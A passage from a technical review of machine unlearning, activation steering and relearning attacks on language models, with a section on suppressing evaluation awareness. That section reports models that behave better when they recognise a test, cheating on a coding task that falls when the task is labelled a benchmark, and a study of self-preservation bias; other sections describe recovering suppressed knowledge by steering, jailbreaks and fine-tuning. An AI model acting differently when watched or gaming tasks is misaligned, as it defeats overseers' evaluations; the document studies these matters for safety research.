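$$\Delta_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

Taking the difference should cancel the wording that the two questions share and leave what the model associates with the concept. If the model knows the concept, they expect the differences $\Delta_i$ from many questions to point in similar directions. If it doesn't, the differences should scatter, which they call activation fragmentation. For one measure of this, they divide the questions into ten batches, average the differences in each, and compute the mean squared distance between the resulting unit vectors. The result is 0 when all ten vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they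 are all perpendicular to each other.

In all ten chat models tested, the differences were less scattered for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about TOFU's invented authors, by an average of 1.2 on the 0-to-2 scale. However, the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors. Replacing different people's names could scatter the differences whether or not the model knew the people.

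Peleg and colleagues then used five methods to unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare from three models, and attacked the resulting models in four ways. Across 44 or 45 runs, more scattered activations went with less recovery when the prompt contained worked examples (rank correlation −0.51). A related measure of scatter best predicted recovery by steering, but there more scatter went with more recovery (correlation +0.48). No measure reliably predicted whether an attacker could tell which texts had been in the training data.

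They suggest, but have not tested, that examples in the prompt work through the model's own generation, which may need one coherent direction, while steering and optimised suffixes can use many. Worked examples also hardly improved the unlearned models' answers, so the first correlation concerns small differences. Fragmentation could help decide which models to examine first, but a single score can't show whether knowledge is recoverable, because the same score can mean opposite things under different attacks.

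The study doesn't compare the unlearned model with one retrained without Harry Potter. Peleg and colleagues explain that pretraining such a model would cost too much, so they use invented authors to represent ignorance. The invented authors show what a model looks like when it was never trained on a concept, but not what it would look like if it had never been trained on Harry Potter.

### What a sound probe test needs

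The held-out answers should be impossible to work out from the training answers. On TOFU, that means keeping all the questions about an author on the same side of the split. Independent facts are even better, such as the invented birthdays Deeb and Roger used in their retraining tests.

The same probe, trained the same way, should then be run on the original model, the unlearned model and several retrained models. Shuffled labels show how well the probe can do by chance, and a network with random weights shows how much it gets from the input alone. When retraining is impossible, as with knowledge from pretraining, independent facts and shuffled labels can still rule out some explanations, but they can't replace the retrained models as a baseline.

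A low probe score can also be misleading. When Rupa and Andy trained a model against a probe's own direction, a new probe in the last layer got every held-out text wrong, so reversing its answers would have got every one right. They therefore report the higher of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This raises the score expected by chance to about 0.66 with seven texts, so the result has to be compared with scores from shuffled labels instead of 0.5. Even when a linear probe scores at chance, a nonlinear one might still recover the answer, as the theory of linear erasure implies.

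Even a well-controlled probe doesn't measure how easily the model could use the information again. Yong and colleagues trained their classifiers further on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on it. Seven of ten models that had never seen the class reached 90%, in 44 to 48 passes. SSD took 25 to 35, which fits its higher probe score. Amnesiac had a higher probe score than SSD but never reached 90% in three attempts. SCRUB, whose probe score matched the retrained model's, took only four or five passes, but its accuracy on the other nine classes had fallen to zero by then.

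## Can training delete what steering only hides?

If a probe can read a supposedly forgotten answer from a model's hidden states, an engineer can keep training the model until the probe fails. Several methods do something like this, and their developers often call the result erasure, although a failed probe is evidence about the activations and not the weights. A better test is whether the model relearns the material faster than a model that was never trained on it.

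### Training against the best decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues, who extracted answers from unlearned models by training new decoders, also proposed a method to prevent this, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS). An inner step holds the model's weights $\theta$ fixed and trains a decoder $\phi_\ell$ at each of $n$ layers to predict forget-set text from the hidden states. Let $D_\ell(\theta, \phi_\ell)$ be this decoder's average prediction error, and $\phi_\ell^*$ the decoder with the lowest error. An outer step then changes the model's weights to minimise

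$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{n} \sum_\ell D_\ell(\theta, \phi_\ell^*)$$

Because of the minus sign, this step raises the decoders' errors. PARS uses NPO's forget loss, and its retain loss is the ordinary prediction error on the retain set. It updates all the model's weights. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the decoders read layers 24, 26, 28 and 30.

The decoders must be updated as the model trains. Otherwise, their error can rise even if the information has only moved to a direction they don't use. The best decoder's error is at most $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ nats per token, because a decoder can always ignore the hidden state and give all 32,000 tokens the same probability. Training can therefore raise the best decoder's error only by making the hidden states less informative to such decoders. Even the best decoder here is linear and covers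 only a few layers, so PARS could leave information in a nonlinear form or at other layers.

To test for relearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. These are the scores on MUSE's news articles before and after:

| Llama 2 7B | Verbatim text | Questions about the articles |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
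| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

The original model scored 56.3 on verbatim text and 63.7 on the questions. PARS therefore regained 47% of the verbatim gap, compared with 70% for SURE and 73% for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. On the questions, PARS regained 22% of the gap, compared with 43% for SURE and 36% for SAM.

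SimNPO's final verbatim score is higher than the original model's, so the model must have learned some of the text for the first time during the 75 steps. Part of PARS's 26.8 could also be new learning. Giving the same 75 steps to a model retrained without the articles would show how much, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

PARS had no such advantage on TOFU, where the score is the share of replies that a separate language model judges to imply the right answer. The original model scored 26.7, compared with 18.6 after NPO and 13.0 after PARS. After relearning, the NPO and PARS models both scored 20.4, a gain of 1.8 points for NPO and 7.4 for PARS.

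Reisizadeh and colleagues make stronger claims in their introduction, including "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, which the score of 13.0 contradicts. They also report that PARS lowered MUSE's verbatim and question scores after relearning by 61% and 19% relative to SAM, but their results show reductions of 35% and 10%. For the best of 64 sampled answers on TOFU, they report a reduction of 82.7%, but the score fell from 84.3 to 73.7, about 13%. The appendix doesn't explain these differences.

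PARS's very low Min-K%++ score on TOFU is counted as a success but may be a warning sign. Min-K%++ measures how likely a text's least likely tokens are under a model. The score was −1.8 for the original model, between −6.3 and −3.1 for the other methods, and −104.6 for PARS. Lower scores suggest less memorization, but the right target is a retrained model's score, which the paper doesn't report. As with GUARD-IT, an attacker could look for text that the model scores as unusually unlikely.

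PARS added about two hours to training runs that took one or two hours with NPO. With four decoders, it also needed 15% more GPU memory on MUSE and 50% more on TOFU.

### Training against one direction

Rupa and Andy constrain much less of the hidden state. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, uses the probe they built to tell memorized texts from paraphrases. At each chosen depth $d$, it takes the probe's direction $\hat w_d$ and minimises

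$$\lambda_c L_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\lambda}{N|A|} \sum_{d \in A} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \hat w_d \cdot \left[ h_d(p_i) - h_d(c_i) \right] \right)^2$$

where $p_i$ is one of $N$ memorized texts, $c_i$ is its paraphrase, and $A$ is the set of depths. The first term is the prediction error on ordinary text. If the two activations differ by $(3, 4)$ and the probe reads the direction $(1, 0)$, the penalty is 9 and affects only the first entry. Penalising the whole difference would give 25 and also push on the second entry, which the model may need for other tasks.

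Rupa and Andy trained a LoRA adapter on Pythia-70M. The adapter is a small set of new weights that changes each chosen matrix only within a limited number of directions. The original weights stay frozen, so removing the adapter restores the original model. Rupa and Andy refitted the probe every 25 steps because its direction moved during training.

The log-probability of memorized text fell by 3.25 nats per token, leaving a typical token with about 4% of its earlier probability. Ordinary text lost only 0.055 nats, or 0.121 on a different test set. Penalising the whole difference instead suppressed memorized text by between 4.3 and 5.6 nats, but ordinary text then lost at least 0.53 nats.

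The memorization signature remained because this training had only reversed the last-layer probe. It had not constrained activations averaged over all token positions, and when Rupa and Andy tried eight kinds of classifier on those, the best reached an accuracy of 0.979. Training on averaged activations lowered a linear probe's accuracy to 0.548 at depth 3, but the best nonlinear classifier at that depth reached 0.789.

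They did not run a relearning test on models trained with probe-geometry alignment, but they did test other edits on a tiny transformer that had memorized a secret. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps. Fifty steps of training on ordinary text did not bring it back. The secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 in the edited model and below 0.016 in a network that started from random weights and had never known the secret. The test that trained on the secret itself did not include such a network for comparison.

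### Erasing features and activation signatures

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) trains a LoRA adapter to suppress sparse-autoencoder features. It first selects features that are active on many more tokens of the forget set than of the retain set, then keeps those whose total activity is also much higher on the forget set. One loss lowers these features' activity on forget-set text, and a second keeps the hidden states for retain-set text close to the original ones. A third keeps the hidden states close to the originals for 20 harmless sentences about the forget-set topic, so that the model can still write fluently about it.

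CRISP lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, compared with 34.5% for RMU. It was also more selective, lowering accuracy on ordinary biology questions from 76.8% to 74.1%, while RMU lowered it to 67.8%. But CRISP's loss measures only the chosen features, so a model could reach a low loss by encoding the same facts along directions that the autoencoder assigns to other features. Ashuach and colleagues did not test relearning, and they note that information may persist in distributed representations.

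*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a form of directional ablation. Its Knowledge Immunization Framework (KIF) computes a direction for a person by subtracting the mean of artificial noise vectors from the mean activation on prompts about that person. A gated module removes this direction when the activation's projection onto it is unusually large. Each time this happens, KIF records the prompt, a refusal and the model's original answer. It then trains a LoRA adapter to prefer the refusal, with extra penalties on the original answer and the person's name, and the module is no longer needed after training.

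On TOFU's 10% split, KIF kept the original Llama 2 7B model's utility and reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.45 for SimNPO. This is evidence only about the model's outputs, and Nullify scored almost as well on the 5% split without changing any weights.

Mahmood and colleagues also classify some results as "true erasure". A model qualifies if it names the person in at most 5% of replies and scores below 1 on a measure of the name's probability early in a reply. Both criteria measure how readily the model produces the name, which the training directly penalises. The thresholds are also applied inconsistently, since Llama 3.1 8B trained without the name penalty met both, at 3.33% and 0.275, but was classified as unstable. Mahmood and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or later fine-tuning.

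### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still relearn it quickly. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a clean model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the clean model's output probabilities on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialized network to match the same outputs.

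All three models now behaved almost identically. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared each model's fastest recovery. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the clean model learned it, while the network that had started from random weights was about as slow as the clean model. They found the same pattern when the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

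The difference must therefore have come from the starting weights. Rupa and Andy's small transformer supports this conclusion, since it imitated a clean network but kept its memorization signature. Even a perfect match to the retrained reference model's outputs does not prove that the information was deleted.

A clean model is usually unavailable, so Lee and colleagues tried unlearned models as teachers. They first suppressed the unwanted ability with GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt (MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text). They then trained a randomly initialised student on the suppressed model's outputs. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the clean model.

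This works because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Information that the teacher encodes along directions its output layer ignores cannot reach the student, for the same reason that output tests miss it. But the student can still learn whatever those outputs reveal. The RMU teacher answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division questions correctly, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and distillation protected the RMU student less well.

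Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha \beta N$$

where $\theta$ are the suppressed model's weights and $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 give 0.26. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the clean model's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining. It required labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering means checking all of it.

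The results were less clear-cut for Gemma 2 2B on WMDP. With $\alpha$ at 0.25 and $\beta$ at zero, the damage step multiplied every weight by 0.75. UNDO slowed relearning for both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining did.

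### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Before training a model, a developer can try to keep the knowledge out by filtering the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their pipeline flags documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist, and a small classifier can then select which of these to remove. About 8.4% of the pretraining documents matched the blocklist, and the strictest version removed them all. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

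Always choosing the longest option on WMDP's biology questions gives 46% accuracy, so a score well above the 25% expected from guessing doesn't necessarily show hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered these questions too, dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others.

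The filtered models scored near chance on that version and lost no measurable general ability. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers related to the removed topics. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after pretraining, whose protections earlier studies could usually undo within a few hundred steps.

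The comparison with circuit breaking is especially relevant to steering because circuit breaking, like RMU, trains a model to move its activations on harmful text. It moves them until they are perpendicular to the original ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

The filtered models could still answer questions about a paper when O'Brien and colleagues put its abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt. Filtering also can't satisfy a deletion request made after pretraining unless the developer trains the model again.

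O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can already run 100 training steps can easily run 10,000. Good training data may be the greater obstacle, since building the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

### How much training restores the knowledge?

These methods are hard to rank because the researchers used different models, data and relearning tests. The table compares the evidence they collected.

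| Method | Further training on the forgotten material | Outcome | Comparison with a model that never had the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARS | 75 steps | About half of the lost verbatim recall returned on MUSE | None |
| Probe-geometry alignment | Not tested | Unknown | None |
| CRISP | Not tested | Unknown | None |
| KIF | Not tested | Unknown | Outputs only |
| Old weights matched to a clean model | 500 steps | Fast relearning | Much faster |
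| Fresh student of an unlearned model | 500 steps | Slow relearning | About equal in the best cases |
| Document filtering | About 10,000 steps | Strong resistance | The filtered model is itself the comparison, apart from documents the filter missed |

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares RMU and filtering more directly. It counts the fine-tuning tokens an attacker needs to bring a protected model back to the level of an unprotected one. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, RMU took 13 times fewer tokens to undo than filtering individual hazardous tokens out of the pretraining data, and 1.5 times fewer than filtering out whole documents. RMU also lost its resistance faster as models grew.

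The factor of 1.5, which may seem small beside O'Brien and colleagues' results, applies to full recovery, a demanding endpoint. The RMU model's prediction error dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. RMU's weakness would therefore help an attacker who needs only part of the knowledge more than the factor suggests.

Relearning can also be slower than in a model that never had the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) combines document filtering with active suppression of the target topic during pretraining. At every model size tested, the combination more than doubled resistance to fine-tuning on that topic, compared with either filtering alone or RMU. If the filtered model already had almost none of the knowledge, having less of it cannot fully explain the extra resistance. Suppression may have made the topic harder to learn. Fast relearning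 is still good evidence that knowledge survived, but slow relearning can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model has become harder to train on that topic.

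## When is suppression enough?

Suppression leaves the information in the model, so whether it is enough depends on who might try to recover the information and what access they have. Someone with the weights can remove the suppression, while someone who can only send prompts has to find one that draws out the information despite it.

### Models behind an interface

When a company runs a model on its own servers, users can't switch off a steering vector or read the activations, so suppression can keep something out of most replies. Suppression is sometimes better than deletion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of a model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can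 use it directly. Deleting the hazardous knowledge from the weights would have taken it away from these vetted users too.

These safeguards use classifiers to check conversations. Like them, run-time steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, and engineers can adjust it quickly. With GUARD-IT, a company can add or withdraw a deletion request by recomputing the stored vectors, which took Turani and colleagues 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one GPU.

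Users may not know that suppression is in place. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against helping people develop frontier AI models. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that, in a narrow set of cases, Anthropic would modify queries and steer the model without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic switched within 48 hours to openly sending such requests to an older model. With hidden steering, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the company has suppressed it.

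Users who can reach the model only through an interface may still recover suppressed information through methods such as jailbreaks, repeated sampling and, if the interface returns token probabilities, a search for unusually unlikely text. Employees with access to the weights, and anyone who steals the weights, have the original model.

### Fine-tuning and published weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. The company can still steer the fine-tuned model and check prompts with a separate gate, since the customer's training changes neither the steering vector nor the gate. But the company computed the vector for the original weights, and fine-tuning may change how the model represents the topic. A customer could also train the model to answer coded questions that the gate doesn't recognise.

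Suppression built into the weights is even less secure when customers can fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning changes those weights directly. Even training on arithmetic can undo most of RMU's effect, so a company can't protect an RMU model just by screening customers' training data for hazardous text. It would have to repeat its tests of what the model has forgotten on every fine-tuned version.

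If the weights are public, run-time steering gives no protection. Suppression trained into the weights affects people who use the model as released, which may be enough for a habit that few people want to restore, such as an irritating style of writing. It isn't enough for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, because one person can undo the suppression and share the result, and the developer can't recall the copies. There is much better evidence for filtering such knowledge out of the pretraining data.

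### Personal data and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. Whether this right extends to a model's weights depends on whether the weights contain personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about that.

In 2024, the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that large language models store no personal data. *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024) reports its conclusion that people's rights under the GDPR can't apply to the model itself. People can still request access, correction or erasure for the inputs and outputs of a system that uses the model. On this view, an output filter or a steering vector might be enough to satisfy an erasure request.

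The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected such a general rule in December 2024. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. To count as anonymous, it has to meet two conditions for every person whose data went into training:

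1. The likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood that someone could obtain the data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can access. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

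Output filters and run-time steering mainly help with the second condition. The EDPB notes that measures aimed at outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries without reducing the risk of direct extraction. Suppressing one person's details doesn't make a model anonymous if the model still reveals someone else's.

Suppression can still count in a company's favour. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process personal data has to weigh them against the rights of the people concerned. The EDPB includes output filters, and later training that attempts to "remove or suppress personal data", among the measures that may tip this balance. If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, however, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible and the step is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. In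 judging what is proportionate, the authority may consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining.

The EDPB's standard for anonymity depends on what people could realistically extract from a model, whereas researchers define deletion as matching a model trained without the data. A model could therefore still be anonymous if it kept a trace of the data that nobody could recover by reasonable means. But in Xiang and colleagues' tests, subtracting a single direction brought back forgotten facts. If outsiders had the weights of a model like that, its developer would struggle to show that the risk of extraction was insignificant.

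Orsingher and colleagues argue that run-time steering conflicts with the right to be forgotten, because its effect is temporary and the knowledge stays in the model. Their method uses steering during training to change the weights, which makes the effect permanent. However, recovery tests on RMU showed that a permanent change can still suppress knowledge without removing it.

### Suppressing a model's representation of being tested

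Some uses of suppression don't require deleting the information. For example, safety evaluators worry that a model may behave better when it represents its situation as a test (evaluation awareness). To check, they suppress that representation during an experiment and see whether the model behaves worse.

It is hard to check whether suppressing evaluation awareness works, because evaluators usually don't know how the model would behave outside a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, the researchers trained a model whose behavior in deployment they knew. The training documents described it as a model that uses Python type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds, are harmless and easy to count. Adding a steering vector during evaluations made the model act as if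 it were in deployment. Evaluation awareness that arises in ordinary training may be harder to suppress than awareness that researchers put there.

Anthropic tried suppression on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had no such built-in marker. It computed three vectors from matched pairs of prompts. The first contrasted agents that did and did not recognise a test, the second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that did and did not change their behaviour when observed. For controls, it used pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

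Anthropic subtracted each vector at all layers with a strength of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest edit that didn't produce degenerate or otherwise unusual text. Anthropic then ran automated audits, in which other models act out scenarios with the model and grade its behaviour.

Subtracting the awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Most of the increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The control vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

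Experiments on open models gave mixed results. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks, but that effects varied between models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating an awareness direction in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B hardly changed its score for self-preservation bias. Steering to induce awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the rate of keywords that suggest awareness from 0.8% to 5.2%. Because the starting rate was only 0.8%, there may have been almost no awareness to suppress.

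The influence of evaluation awareness may be growing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a large effect from changing the prompt instead of the activations. On a coding task designed to tempt models into cheating, adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as very tentative.

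Developers don't always measure this effect. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

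### Does the model still represent the test?

A change in behaviour doesn't show that the representation is gone. Anthropic subtracted a fixed vector, which leaves tests and ordinary requests as easy to tell apart as before at the first layer where the edit acts.

The vectors may also capture only part of the representation. Anthropic built a separate probe from prompts that did or did not describe the situation as a test, and found that it was noisy and agreed only weakly with a method that translates activations into written descriptions. Using those descriptions and the model's own text, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns in its audits, compared with about 0.3% in a sample of real coding sessions.

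A steered model that mentions tests less often may have stopped representing them, or it may still represent them without writing about them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures representation and mentions separately in six open models, using a probe for the activations and a judge model for the text. Running a newly trained probe on the steered activations, including those at later layers, would help distinguish these cases.

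The edit might also work for a reason unrelated to tests. If an awareness vector overlaps with a refusal direction, subtracting it could make the model more compliant whether or not the model represents its input as a test. Comparing the edit with random vectors doesn't rule this out, because they probably overlap very little with the refusal direction. To check, evaluators could apply the same edit to harmful requests from real use, where evaluation awareness is rare. If compliance rose just as much there, evaluation awareness couldn't be the explanation.

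"Being tested" may be several concepts. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that Qwen3.6-27B became less aligned when steered towards a representation of grading by a program instead of a person. A vector for tests in general could combine parts that improve behaviour with parts that harm it.

The same representation can also accompany good or bad behaviour. When Anthropic examined activations from an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found transcripts in which the model represented that it was being evaluated, never mentioned it, and behaved well. In others, it represented the situation as fake and as a test of whether it would refuse, but complied anyway.

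Suppression can be enough when evaluators want to predict a model's behaviour outside tests, because they only need to cancel the influence of its evaluation-awareness representation. A clear increase in bad behaviour, larger than control vectors produce, is a useful warning. But if behaviour doesn't change, either evaluation awareness had no effect on it or the edit failed to suppress that awareness.

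### Steering during fine-tuning

Steering can also help prevent a model from learning an unwanted trait. In preventative steering, engineers add a vector for the trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. The vector supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

Suppose a model's activations have a projection of 1 onto a direction for hallucination, and a projection of 5 would fit the training data best. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the projection is 5. If engineers add a vector of 4 units along this direction throughout training, the total is already 5, so there is no pressure to change the weights along it. When they remove the vector afterwards, the projection returns to 1. If they added 5 units instead, training would push the weights' own contribution down to 0.

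*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* tests whether a model can learn new facts this way without becoming more likely to make things up. The researchers suspected that ordinary fine-tuning would have this side effect because it teaches the model to state things that were not in its earlier training. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, with 20 versions of each fact.

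Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on reworded questions about these facts from about 6% to 93%. The researchers then looked for the steering strength that would return hallucination to its original level. Steering the fine-tuned model at run time did so, but it lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37% and also reduced MMLU accuracy. Preventative steering preserved MMLU accuracy and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%, keeping about 84% of the gain from fine-tuning, compared with 36% for run-time steering. The hallucination score came from only 20 questions, with ten replies to each.

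Preventative steering also did little harm when the training data didn't encourage the trait. On ordinary medical data and on text the model had written itself, it hardly affected MMLU accuracy. Scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, as we would expect from the example with 5 units.

Run-time steering didn't change the weights that had scored 93%, so the missing answers would return if someone turned the steering off. Preventative steering produced different weights. The model may never have learned the facts behind the missing 14 points, or it may have learned them but become less likely to state them.
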